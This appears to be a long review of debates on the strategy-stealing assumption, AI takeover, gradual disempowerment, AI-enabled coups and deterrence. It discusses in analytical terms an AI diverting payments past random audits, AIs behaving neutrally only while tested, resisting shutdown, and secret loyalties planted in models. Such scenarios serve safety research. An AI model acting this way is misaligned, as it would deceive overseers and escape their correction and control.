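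A temporary difference in growth rates reduces people's share far less than a permanent one. If the AI tripled its holdings each year for three years while people doubled theirs, and both then grew at the same rate, the AI's share would rise from 1% to about 3.3% and stay there. So the argument can still hold if aligned AI is somewhat less effective than unaligned AI for a while. If the gap is permanent, however small, the argument fails unless growth stops before the gap adds up or people do something other than copy the AI. Christiano thought people could do more than copy, since a majority can also stop a minority.

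### What copying requires

Taylor's coalition can copy a mixed strategy only if it knows the probability with which its opponents choose each action, and real competitors hide this information. Xu pointed out that hedge funds keep their methods secret to prevent copying, and suggested that research into how AI systems work internally could help people learn the strategies those systems use.

If nobody has private knowledge of X, the majority can in principle do without this information. The contest between C and D is then a two-player game with a fixed total, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies if the list of actions is finite. Since C has a reply worth at least k/(k+1) to every policy D might choose, the theorem implies that C also has a single policy that guarantees at least that much on average against all of them. C would have to work out this policy rather than copy it from D. If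 D knows something about X that C doesn't, this argument fails, as in the example of the ten sites, where people who couldn't see the AI's choice would have to guess.

Knowing a strategy also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. A person could understand how AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, searches through future moves but be unable to search through as many. Xu argued that skill and information can partly replace each other. A hedge fund without good machine-learning engineers could still copy a rival's trading model if it had the rival's code and data. A very competent fund might need no information beyond the goal of making as much money as possible. The best reason to insist that people have AI as capable as any rival's is that such an AI could often find an equally good strategy on its own.

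In Taylor's games, everyone also acts once and at the same time. In practice, people usually have to see a strategy used before they can copy it. Suppose that a new method doubles its user's holdings every year, and that people need a year to copy it, during which their own holdings don't grow. An AI that started with 1% of all holdings would then have about 2%. If both sides grew equally from then on, its share would stay there, so the majority's loss would be small and happen only once. But if the method consisted of taking something that only one party could have, such as the only good site for a mine, copying it a year later would achieve nothing.

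Taylor's own main doubt was about what the players copy. In the theorem, players choose actions from a list, and each action has the same effect whoever chooses it. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on a player's location and existing resources. A company that copied a rival's decision to build a port would gain nothing if its land had no coast. Taylor therefore suggested treating an "action" as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources. The inland company would then copy the reasoning that led its rival to build a port, and might build a railway.

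Xu made a similar suggestion about strategies that people would never want to copy literally. An AI might increase its power by killing everyone, which would not increase people's power, but people might still be able to copy the way of thinking that produced the plan and use it for something else. Taylor did not find it obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour, and left this as a question for further work. Even a perfect copy of the AI's way of thinking would give people equally good plans only if they had equally good options.

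## The view that people and AI systems do not play a symmetric game

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, many of which are reasons why people's options might be worse than an AI's. Ten of the eleven fall into four groups. Some give people worse means of gaining influence, some make people easier to harm, some depend on what each side is willing to do, and one depends on how well each side's members work together. The remaining one is the possibility that many civilizations like ours exist inside simulations. Christiano thought this could change which strategies are best, but he saw no obvious way for it to break the assumption.

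### Unequal means

Unlike an action in Taylor's games, building a very capable AI may help some people and not others. If every such AI ended up with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else.

In a milder version of the problem, alignment works, but better for some goals than for others. In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden described this as an advantage for goals that are easy to check. A company can check its profits every quarter, but it is much harder to check whether people's lives have gone well. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) gives an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which an AI is told to make money for Google and also to put the world in a good place. If making money is easier, the AI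 may do a lot of that and very little to improve the world, although nobody chose that balance.

Institutions can have the same bias. If large organizations work best when they pursue measurable goals, a society may end up pursuing those goals too. Christiano thought institutions were still too weak for this to be an urgent problem. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one of them, but it depends on its workers and shareholders, and it passes most of its influence on to them through wages and dividends.

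Safety measures may also make an AI less capable. An AI that asks for permission and avoids risky actions could be slower than one that does neither. And people may hold back a capable AI because they can't tell whether it is safe. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists this lack of trust among the reasons well-behaved AIs might fail to protect people from badly behaved ones.

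In December 2022, Christiano forecast that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, forecast 1% to 5%. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much safety work might slow people down relative to a rival AI. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all resources and its holdings grow by 30% a year. People hold the rest, and their holdings would also grow by 30% a year, but safety work reduces that growth by the same proportion as it takes from their investment. If safety takes 50%, people's holdings grow by 15% a year and the AI catches up after about 37 years. If safety takes 5%, the AI catches up after about 400 years, and if it takes 1%, after about 2,000.

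These figures probably overstate the cost, since some safety research also makes AI more useful. But a group that spends too little on safety may have no aligned AI at all. Alfour also doubted that the money would buy much progress, since funders find it hard to tell which alignment work is useful.

### Unequal vulnerability

A game between two sides with identical weapons is still asymmetric if the weapons do more damage to one side. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" (quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*). Christiano pointed out that machines also have a weakness, their dependence on complicated infrastructure, which could be a smaller or larger liability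 than people's need for a living environment.

An aligned AI has a second reason to keep people alive. If its goal is to do what its users want, and they haven't yet worked out what they want, it needs them alive to find out. Christiano suggested that, as a last resort, an AI could put people into cold storage and revive them later. He thought this was workable but almost certainly wouldn't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it.

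An attacker could also change what users want without harming them. An AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" will serve someone else's ends if that person can persuade Paul. People could protect themselves by avoiding anyone who might manipulate them, but most would find that a miserable way to live. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, which would give their supporters an advantage even if nobody used deception.

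People's values also change over time. A sixteenth-century nobleman with specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano called this the most obvious and important way strategy stealing has failed in the past. An AI that doesn't age could in principle keep the same goals for much longer.

Christiano nevertheless worried perhaps ten times less about ordinary change between generations than about other kinds of value drift. He thought that people today have their values because earlier generations gave way, and that later generations may be wiser. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand over to a new generation. He was less comfortable with stranger changes, such as those genetic engineering might bring.

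Caring about value drift can put an agent at a disadvantage. The philosopher Carlsmith noted in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, that an agent who is indifferent to its successors' values doesn't have to spend resources controlling them.

### Unequal willingness

People use most of their resources to live their lives. Suppose an AI controls 1% of all resources and uses its whole share to gain long-run influence, while people control 99% and use a tenth of theirs for this. The AI then puts in 1% of all resources and people put in 9.9%, so if influence is proportional to the resources used to gain it, the AI gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

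Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that "doesn't change the basic dynamics". That is true only if people later save as much as the AI does, since a lasting gap in growth compounds. Wei Dai also thought the reply was too quick, because people might on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term, and even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano answered that he did worry about people neglecting the future, especially that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He said this probably belonged on his list too.

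People would find it harder to copy an AI's reckless risk-taking than its saving. Suppose a new technology doubles its user's holdings but has a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI that holds 1% of resources and cares only about its own average share would use it, because its share would rise to almost 2%, or about 1.9% on average after accounting for the risk of extinction.

- **They leave the technology alone.** They keep 98% of a future that has a 95% chance of existing, which is worth about 93% on average.
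- **They use it once, for all their holdings.** They return to a 99% share, but everyone has now run the 5% risk twice, and people's average falls to about 89%.
- **They divide into 99 groups, as in Taylor's proof, and each group uses it separately.** With the AI's use included, everyone runs the risk 100 times. The chance of surviving is about 0.6%.

So the majority does best by refusing to copy, even though it loses some of its share. It would do better still if it could stop the AI from using the technology. More generally, Finnveden pointed out that a small group has less reason to avoid such risks, because most of the loss falls on others.

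Christiano didn't consider recklessness a big problem, since he thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai replied that some people might cause extinction deliberately, for example to end suffering, and could build an AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

Moral rules can have the same effect as caution. People who refuse to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a rival who does all three, and Carlsmith thought this a serious reason to doubt the assumption. His most extreme example is a rival with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such a rival might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Two rivals who wanted the galaxy for something else could agree not to burn it, but a locust-like rival would have no reason to agree.

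How much this matters depends on whether whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it using few resources. A commenter on the talk thought that was about 80% likely, and so estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would reduce the future's value by perhaps 20%.

### A threat that the majority cannot copy

Threats are the clearest example of how a small group could get more than its share. Suppose that agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. If those who hold the other 99% give in, each side gets 50%. If they refuse, both sides get nothing if the small group carries out its threat, and the shares stay at 99% and 1% if it backs down.

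Let p be the chance that the minority carries out its threat if the majority refuses. The majority gets 99 × (1 − p) on average if it refuses and 50 if it gives in, so it does better on average to give in when p is greater than 49/99, or about 49.5%.

The majority could make the same kind of threat to demand the minority's last 1%, but it would have far more to lose. Suppose a threat ends in destruction with probability r and otherwise succeeds. The minority expects 50 × (1 − r) if it threatens and keeps 1 if it does nothing, so threatening raises its expected share as long as r is below 98%. The majority expects 100 × (1 − r) and already has 99, so it gains on average only if r is below 1%. This difference comes entirely from the size of the two groups, and it becomes even larger if the minority doesn't mind the world being destroyed.

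The example also breaks the zero-sum condition, since both sides lose if the minority carries out the threat. The majority can't count on getting whatever the minority doesn't, because there may be nothing left. If each of 100 equal players threatened to destroy everything unless it got half, symmetry would still give them all the same expected amount, but that amount could be zero.

If the majority were certain to refuse, a minority that preferred 1% to nothing would have no reason to make the threat. However, the minority might not believe that the majority would refuse, or might have committed itself before finding out. Finnveden described the outcome of such bargaining as unpredictable. The safest remedy is to prevent any small group from acquiring the means to destroy everything, but that is a different strategy from copying.

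### Unequal coordination

An AI with 1% of the world's resources might be a single system, or many copies with one goal. To match it as Taylor's proof describes, the world's eight billion people would have to form 99 groups of about 80 million, each as united as the AI. Even AIs with different goals might cooperate more easily than people do. If they could state their goals precisely, they could agree on a compromise and all work toward it, but people who don't yet know what they want can't write one down.

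Christiano replied that people can pool their resources without first agreeing on how to use them. One way is a lottery. If ten people with equal holdings put everything into a common fund and draw lots for it, each has a one-in-ten chance of controlling it all, so the fund ends up with a single owner while everyone's expected share stays the same. Another way is shared governance, in which people build up resources together and decide later how to divide or use them.

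Both methods require trust. Nine of the ten people in the lottery end up with nothing and must trust the winner not to use the fund against them. Shared governance needs rules that will still hold once the fund is very valuable. Wei Dai was unsure whether coordination would be easy or hard even in the long run, and mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard.

### Opposite conclusions from the same list

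After listing these problems, Christiano still thought it productive to treat the assumption as a plausible default. He acknowledged that there was no clean argument for it, and that anyone who found enough ways for it to fail might eventually stop treating it as a default.

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* is much more negative. It says the term comes from a game theory concept that "basically never applies in a direct sense" to the situations in which AI researchers mention it. It also argues that nobody could realistically make the assumption true, because people would have to find out what a deceptive AI was really planning in order to copy it, and anyone who could do that would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

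The post keeps the idea only as an aid to intuition about contests that depend mainly on one resource. In the video game StarCraft, for instance, the two sides can have quite different armies, but the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run. A commenter on the post went further. The commenter agreed that people would keep their share if the assumption held, but would have ended Christiano's post by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and a waste of time.

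Hubinger, who mentored the more negative post, had earlier praised the assumption as "a great framework", because the ways it fails show which problems people need to solve. Readers of *The strategy-stealing assumption* could also record how likely they thought the assumption was to be a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 named answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. Byrnes gave 20%, Finnveden 21% and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, who posts as TurnTrout, 45%. These readers chose to answer, so they may not be typical, but most didn't share Christiano's confidence.

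Part of the disagreement is about which situation to consider. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep at least 99%. He found it harder to see how they would reach that position. He worried most that people would fail to solve alignment but deploy AI systems anyway, in which case he expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources.

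The answer also affects what people should work on. Wei Dai argued that people should work toward making the strategy-stealing assumption true only if this isn't too hard and a fair share of influence would be enough for them. Otherwise, they might do better by persuading governments to act together, or by gaining a large enough lead to stop anyone from building an unaligned AI.

The assumption is also much stronger if it has to hold against every possible rival. In the discussion after his talk, Carlsmith said it would be surprising if no set of values had any advantage over one's own. He admitted it was a little unfair to search through all possible values for the most dangerous opponent, and that an asymmetry could favour either side. A rival AI might have moral rules of its own, or something fragile to protect. To show that people are at a disadvantage in practice, a critic would have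 to explain why the AIs people actually build are likely to have the dangerous values.

### What could be measured

Researchers could measure several of these asymmetries. A developer can run the same model with and without its safeguards and compare how much work it does. Training experiments can show whether AI learns easily checked goals faster than hard-to-check ones, and persuasion experiments can test whether AI wins people over to some positions more easily than to others. To study coordination, researchers could compare how a team of AI copies and a team of people handle a task that requires joint decisions. Such tests would cover only current systems and fairly small stakes, but they would replace some of the guesses about growth rates with measurements.

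Measurement helps less when people disagree about what counts as a loss. Economists can measure how much people save, but that doesn't settle whether they should save more. Someone who knowingly gives up long-run influence for a better life now hasn't made a mistake by their own standards. The same is true of someone who is content for later generations to have different values, or who would rather lose influence than live in isolation.

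The threat case involves both kinds of question. Technology determines whether 1% of agents could destroy everything, but whether the other 99% should give in depends partly on how much they value each outcome. The 49.5% threshold assumes that half of the future is worth only about half as much to them as nearly all of it. Many people would care far more about survival than about the size of their share. If they rated half of the future at 98 and their original share at 99, they would do better to give in once the chance of destruction exceeded about 1%.

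## When the AI works for the people it might outcompete

An AI that threatens people or races them to distant galaxies is a rival with its own resources, but most AI systems work for a person, a company or a government. Economists call this client the principal. A principal can lose influence to its AI, but the two can't swap places as the players in Hex can.

### What each side can do

The principal can test the AI before using it, read its records, limit its access, retrain it or replace it. The principal can also run several copies and have one check another's work. The AI can't do any of this to its principal, but it does the work and sees the details, so it largely determines what the principal finds out. For example, a manager whose AI conducts a thousand negotiations may read only a one-page summary.

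Taylor's theorem requires both sides to choose from the same list of actions, so it doesn't apply here. A principal who could do the AI's work just as well wouldn't need the AI. The principal needs to keep control of whatever the AI gains, and audits help with that more than copying its strategy does.

Suppose an AI handles a company's payments, and the company checks a random 5% of them. If the AI diverts 60 payments, its chance of escaping every check is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. If it diverts one very large payment, its chance is 95%. The checker's skill also matters. A checker who recognizes only a tenth of the diversions they examine will miss all 60 about 74% of the time. The company can deal with the first weakness by checking every large payment. For the second, it needs a better checker, such as another AI that disputes the payment AI's claims in front of a human judge.

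### Obeying a user who is mistaken

An AI that hides nothing can still leave its user worse off by following bad instructions. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that people make many kinds of mistakes in pursuing their own goals. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do much worse than one that plans for its goal directly, and unaligned AIs could also exploit the mistakes. Wei Dai saw a basic conflict between competing well and being "corrigible", which means letting people correct the AI or shut it down.

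A user who thinks land is a poor investment might tell their AI not to buy any. If the AI obeys, the user will have no land while a rival AI buys all the best sites.

Christiano replied that the AI should follow the user's broader wish to have flexible influence and to control that influence, as the user would judge both on reflection. People often can't tell whether they are in control of a complicated situation, so an AI that protected only their impression of control would offer little protection. The AI would find its plan with whatever procedure its rival had used, so it wouldn't have to watch the rival and imitate it. Christiano thought that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as one that only looked for resources useful for many long-term goals.

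Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AI that follows much narrower wishes, such as to have an appointment scheduled for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The AI that looks safe because it follows narrow wishes might not be the same AI that looks competitive because it follows broad ones. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were only a step in training, and that the AI people finally used would learn from a more capable one.

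They also discussed the possibility that an AI might resist its user's attempt to turn it off if it concludes that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible, but suggested requiring corrigibility anyway as a precaution.

Wei Dai's last example was a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may see that the opponent is getting better positions, but can respond only by letting their own AI choose every move. Christiano thought that an AI whose user understood this argument would do at least as well as one that copied its rivals, because the user would want it to. He then wrote that he wouldn't have much time to continue and might be missing something. Wei Dai posted a summary for him to answer later, and the exchange stopped without agreement. A user who hands over every move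 stays in control only if the AI is right about what they would want on reflection, and neither Wei Dai nor Christiano had shown how to ensure that it would be.

### An AI that serves some goals better than others

Even an AI that understands all of its user's goals may be much better at achieving some than others. In 2020, Hubinger proposed a way to measure this.

Rank every policy the AI could follow by how well it serves a particular goal. Let q be the smallest fraction for which a policy picked at random from the top q of the ranking does at least as well as the AI. The AI's optimization power for that goal is

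−log<sub>2</sub> q,

which is the number of times one must halve the space of policies to find one as good. An AI that matches the top quarter has 2 bits of optimization power, and one that matches the top 1/1,024 has 10. Hubinger suggested giving simple policies more weight in the ranking than complicated ones.

A training method is compatible with strategy stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if the number of bits it produces varies little across its users' possible goals. Suppose a method produces 10 bits when the goal is profit and 2 bits when it is public welfare. The average is 6 and each figure is 4 away from it, so the standard deviation is 4. If both figures were 6, the standard deviation would be zero.

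It would also be zero if both figures were 2, although such an AI would probably lose to a rival with 10. Hubinger's measure compares the goals that one training method can serve, while Christiano's assumption compares rivals. Hubinger acknowledged the difference but expected it to matter little in practice. Copying an existing AI is easier than designing a new one, so the first very capable AIs would probably share the same strengths and weaknesses.

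Hubinger imagines Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, using an AI that is better at making money for the company than at improving the world. Pichai might give the AI a great deal of power to make money without realizing that his other goals will lose out. Or he might realize this and go ahead anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. One reader asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has worked out the others. That might be enough for a company with no competitors, but any other company would fall behind while it waited.

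Hubinger had earlier defined a related property, value-neutrality. A planning procedure is value-neutral if its gain over doing nothing varies little from goal to goal, as measured by the standard deviation. Overseers might then let an AI use plans they can't follow, provided it could show that it produced them with a value-neutral procedure.

Readers objected that no procedure can help someone whose goal is to build perpetual motion machines, so any procedure that helps other people will look biased. Measuring in bits avoids comparing the size of the gains, but it fails when every policy ties for best, as it would for this goal. Readers also objected that an AI might behave neutrally only while people were testing it. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the algorithm inside the AI as well as its output, but agreed that an AI that plans ahead could still cheat.

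### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, without any AI trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and those funded by AI profits might be too.

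Competition would drive the change. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. AI would also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, so companies that insisted on close oversight would lose to those that didn't. Each AI could do exactly what its user asked while the system as a whole drifted away from what people want. Fixing one part of the system could also weaken another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on the people it supported.

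Copying would block only some of these steps. If everyone had an AI that invested as well as anyone else's, people who owned capital could keep their share of it. But a worker's bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, and owning a copy of the AI that does the job doesn't restore that power. A company that copies a competitor's decision to give up human oversight makes the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition, which is close to what Christiano had in mind.

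*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own capital and receive the income from it. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The post's guess is that, if people solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

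Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. In the most plausible version of the argument, according to the critique, about twenty leading AI companies compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people gradually come to accept that AIs spend some resources on projects of their own. Careful investors keep their holdings but become a shrinking minority. This would require AI to remain slightly misaligned for years, which is doubtful, according to the critique, because people could put millions of AIs to work on fixing the problem.

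In an online discussion of the paper, another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, used the strategy-stealing assumption to argue that at least some people would keep power, even without coordinating, if everyone had an aligned AI to represent them. A defender of the paper answered with a simple model. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever is more powerful after a week survives. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive but that its people would no longer be in charge.

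Greenblatt changed the model so that team B asks its AI to make its people as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, B's AI can gain power exactly as A's does and let the people decide later how to use it, so B wins almost half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month on alignment with a 50% chance of success. B still finishes first if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6 = 1/3. The probability that its people win and stay in charge is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

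Greenblatt thought much depended on whether alignment put the careful team at a disadvantage once or in every round. If B ran three such races in a row, each with a new random lead and a month's delay for B, it would win all three only 1/27 of the time (about 4%), compared with 1/8 without the delays.

One of the paper's co-authors thought the answer depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might find more sophisticated ways to commit their own side to a threat first. Taylor's theorem can't settle this because it assumes that a coalition's members already act together.

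*Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on AI continuing to improve throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If mass unemployment or political unrest slowed AI development, people would have more time to respond.

### Coups with AI

People could also lose power much faster, to other people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. The AI might be perfectly aligned with whoever gave it orders.

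Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. A leader could replace them with AI that obeys only the leader. Citizens with equally capable AI but no weapons couldn't copy what such an army does, though a second army could. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A small amount could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

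The head of an AI company could also order its AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until a military deployed one. Copying would make this worse, because every copy would carry the hidden loyalty. Audits of the models, their training data and their code could prevent this. But researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them, and auditors would find it hard to check a company with better technology than their own.

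Equal access to AI would help most against a group that has the best AI to itself. Forethought estimated that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. A group with that workforce would have plans and weapons that nobody else could match. Christiano's argument assumes that people have AI as good as any rival's, and sharing the technology among several independent groups would restore that condition.

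The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy. In April 2025, it described such AI as far beyond existing systems. According to the paper, a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but no one could remove all of them alone.

Readers of the paper disagreed about how such coups would affect the risk of a takeover by AI itself. If an AI seized a country and then handed control to the person who had ordered the coup, that would be evidence that alignment was working. But one reader argued that a coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Forethought likewise warns that even if a coup succeeded, the AI might then turn on the people who had ordered it.

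## The views that rest on power and deterrence instead of copying

Much of the debate about decisive advantage is about who could stop whom, which doesn't depend on anyone copying a rival, just as a government can put down a coup without staging one. People who doubt that an AI or its owner will gain such an advantage may think it impossible, unlikely or preventable. Only an argument that it is impossible would be a proof, and none of the main positions includes such an argument.

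### Pulling ahead

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* starts from the speed at which a system improves, which he writes as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can accelerate after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system begins to supply most of that effort itself, as in his example of the six-month lead. He expected recalcitrance to be low around that point. If the process took minutes, hours or days, people could use only the responses they had prepared in advance. If it took months or years, they would have some time to respond, but too little to set up new institutions. Bostrom called his equation qualitative because nobody knows how to put numbers into it. It supports the claim that a decisive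 advantage is attainable, but it can't be used to calculate how likely one is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are much more certain. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to Adler's review, they compare the problem to spaceflight. Engineers who fail to land a spacecraft lose a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but can try again, whereas people who failed to control a superintelligence would get no second attempt. They think it hardly matters which company or country is ahead, because the AI would defeat all of them, and that people can prevent this only by not building it.

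Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump. During the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If similar progress happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

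He later found a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). If a company is three years ahead and everyone then begins to innovate ten times as fast, its rivals need less than four months to discover what it already knows. Its lead therefore gives it no more advantage than it did before the speedup. To stay three years ahead, the company would need ten times as many secret ideas.

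If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in time would not grow. Kokotajlo compared the projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In practice, a project takes many of its ideas from published work. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and everyone has access to the other 90%, its lead in time shrinks sharply.

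Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely research is spread, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes. He still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain one. He also pointed out that small groups often take control of larger ones. A company that couldn't win a war against the United States might still gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

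### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) examines how a country might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without fighting or manipulating anyone. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do. If every country grew at the same rate, each would keep its share of the world economy, as in Xu's growth argument. But if growth gets faster as an economy gets larger, the leader pulls further ahead.

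A simple example shows how quickly this could happen. One country produces 30 units a year and seven others produce 10 each. Each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, so the leader starts at 30% a year and the others at 10%. If x is a country's output and t is time in years, then

dx/dt = 0.01x², which gives x(t) = x(0) / (1 − 0.01 × x(0) × t).

The leader matches the other seven combined after about 2.2 years. It produces three-quarters of the total after three years and 99% about four months later. Shortly afterwards the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so growth has to slow before then. The leader reaches 99% only if the slowdown comes late enough.

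The result also depends on the seven staying separate. If they shared technology and investment so fully that they grew as one economy, they would start with 70 units and a growth rate of 70% and leave the former leader far behind. Trade and the spread of technology also reduce the leader's advantage, because they let other countries benefit from its growth.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could pass 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so. It sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader thought that even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, and that no person would know the secrets well enough to leak them once AI had replaced human researchers. But the reader added that this would work only if the rest of the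 world did not attack the country or impose a very strong trade embargo. A country could therefore gain a decisive advantage through economic growth, but under conditions that other countries could change.

### Whether the others have time

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the race between attack and defence. Two AIs appear one after the other. The first attacks as soon as it can, the second prepares a defence as soon as it can, and the attack succeeds unless the defence is ready. Let L be the lag between the two AIs, A the time needed to prepare the attack and D the time needed to prepare the defence. The first AI wins if

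A < L + D.

If the defender starts 10 days after the attacker and its defence takes 20 days, any attack ready in less than 30 days succeeds. A defender that works as fast as the attacker always loses because it starts later. The time each AI needs to become capable of attacking or defending cancels out if it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. The first AI then has at least a 92% chance of winning. Suppose instead that the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 12, and that each is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 days. The lag plus the defence time minus the attack time then averages −3 days, with a standard deviation of about 5.2, and the first AI wins about 28% of the time.

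Nobody knows the true values. The simplest version of the model also has only two AIs, which cannot bargain, and leaves out anyone who might disable the first AI before it attacks. Christiano gave such intervention as one reason to doubt that a single company would take over. He wrote in Katja Grace's reading group in 2014 that a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to lose many of its assets to force than to get away with seizing everyone else's. Another reason, he wrote in a 2019 reply to Kokotajlo, is that companies depend on trade, so one that kept its inventions to itself would progress far more slowly than those that sold theirs and bought what they needed.

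He made an exception for rapid and unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of them before anyone had reacted. He thought this was not too likely, and that clearer communication could make it much less likely. He later accepted that a major country, as opposed to a company, could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

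### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage want their own side to have it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, argues that the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of China. A rival has good reason to fear such a policy. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted how a rival would respond. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, roughly as follows.

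1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that no other state could match, and might even be able to disarm its nuclear rivals.
2. Those rivals couldn't rely on its promise not to do so, and would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the project. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of chips is easy to interrupt.
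4. A state that expects this will hold back from a bid for dominance, and may accept inspections and agreed limits instead.

The sabotage could begin with covert tampering and escalate through cyberattacks to missile strikes. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for AI systems designing their successors without human help. MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack, but MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds. It can therefore work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage.

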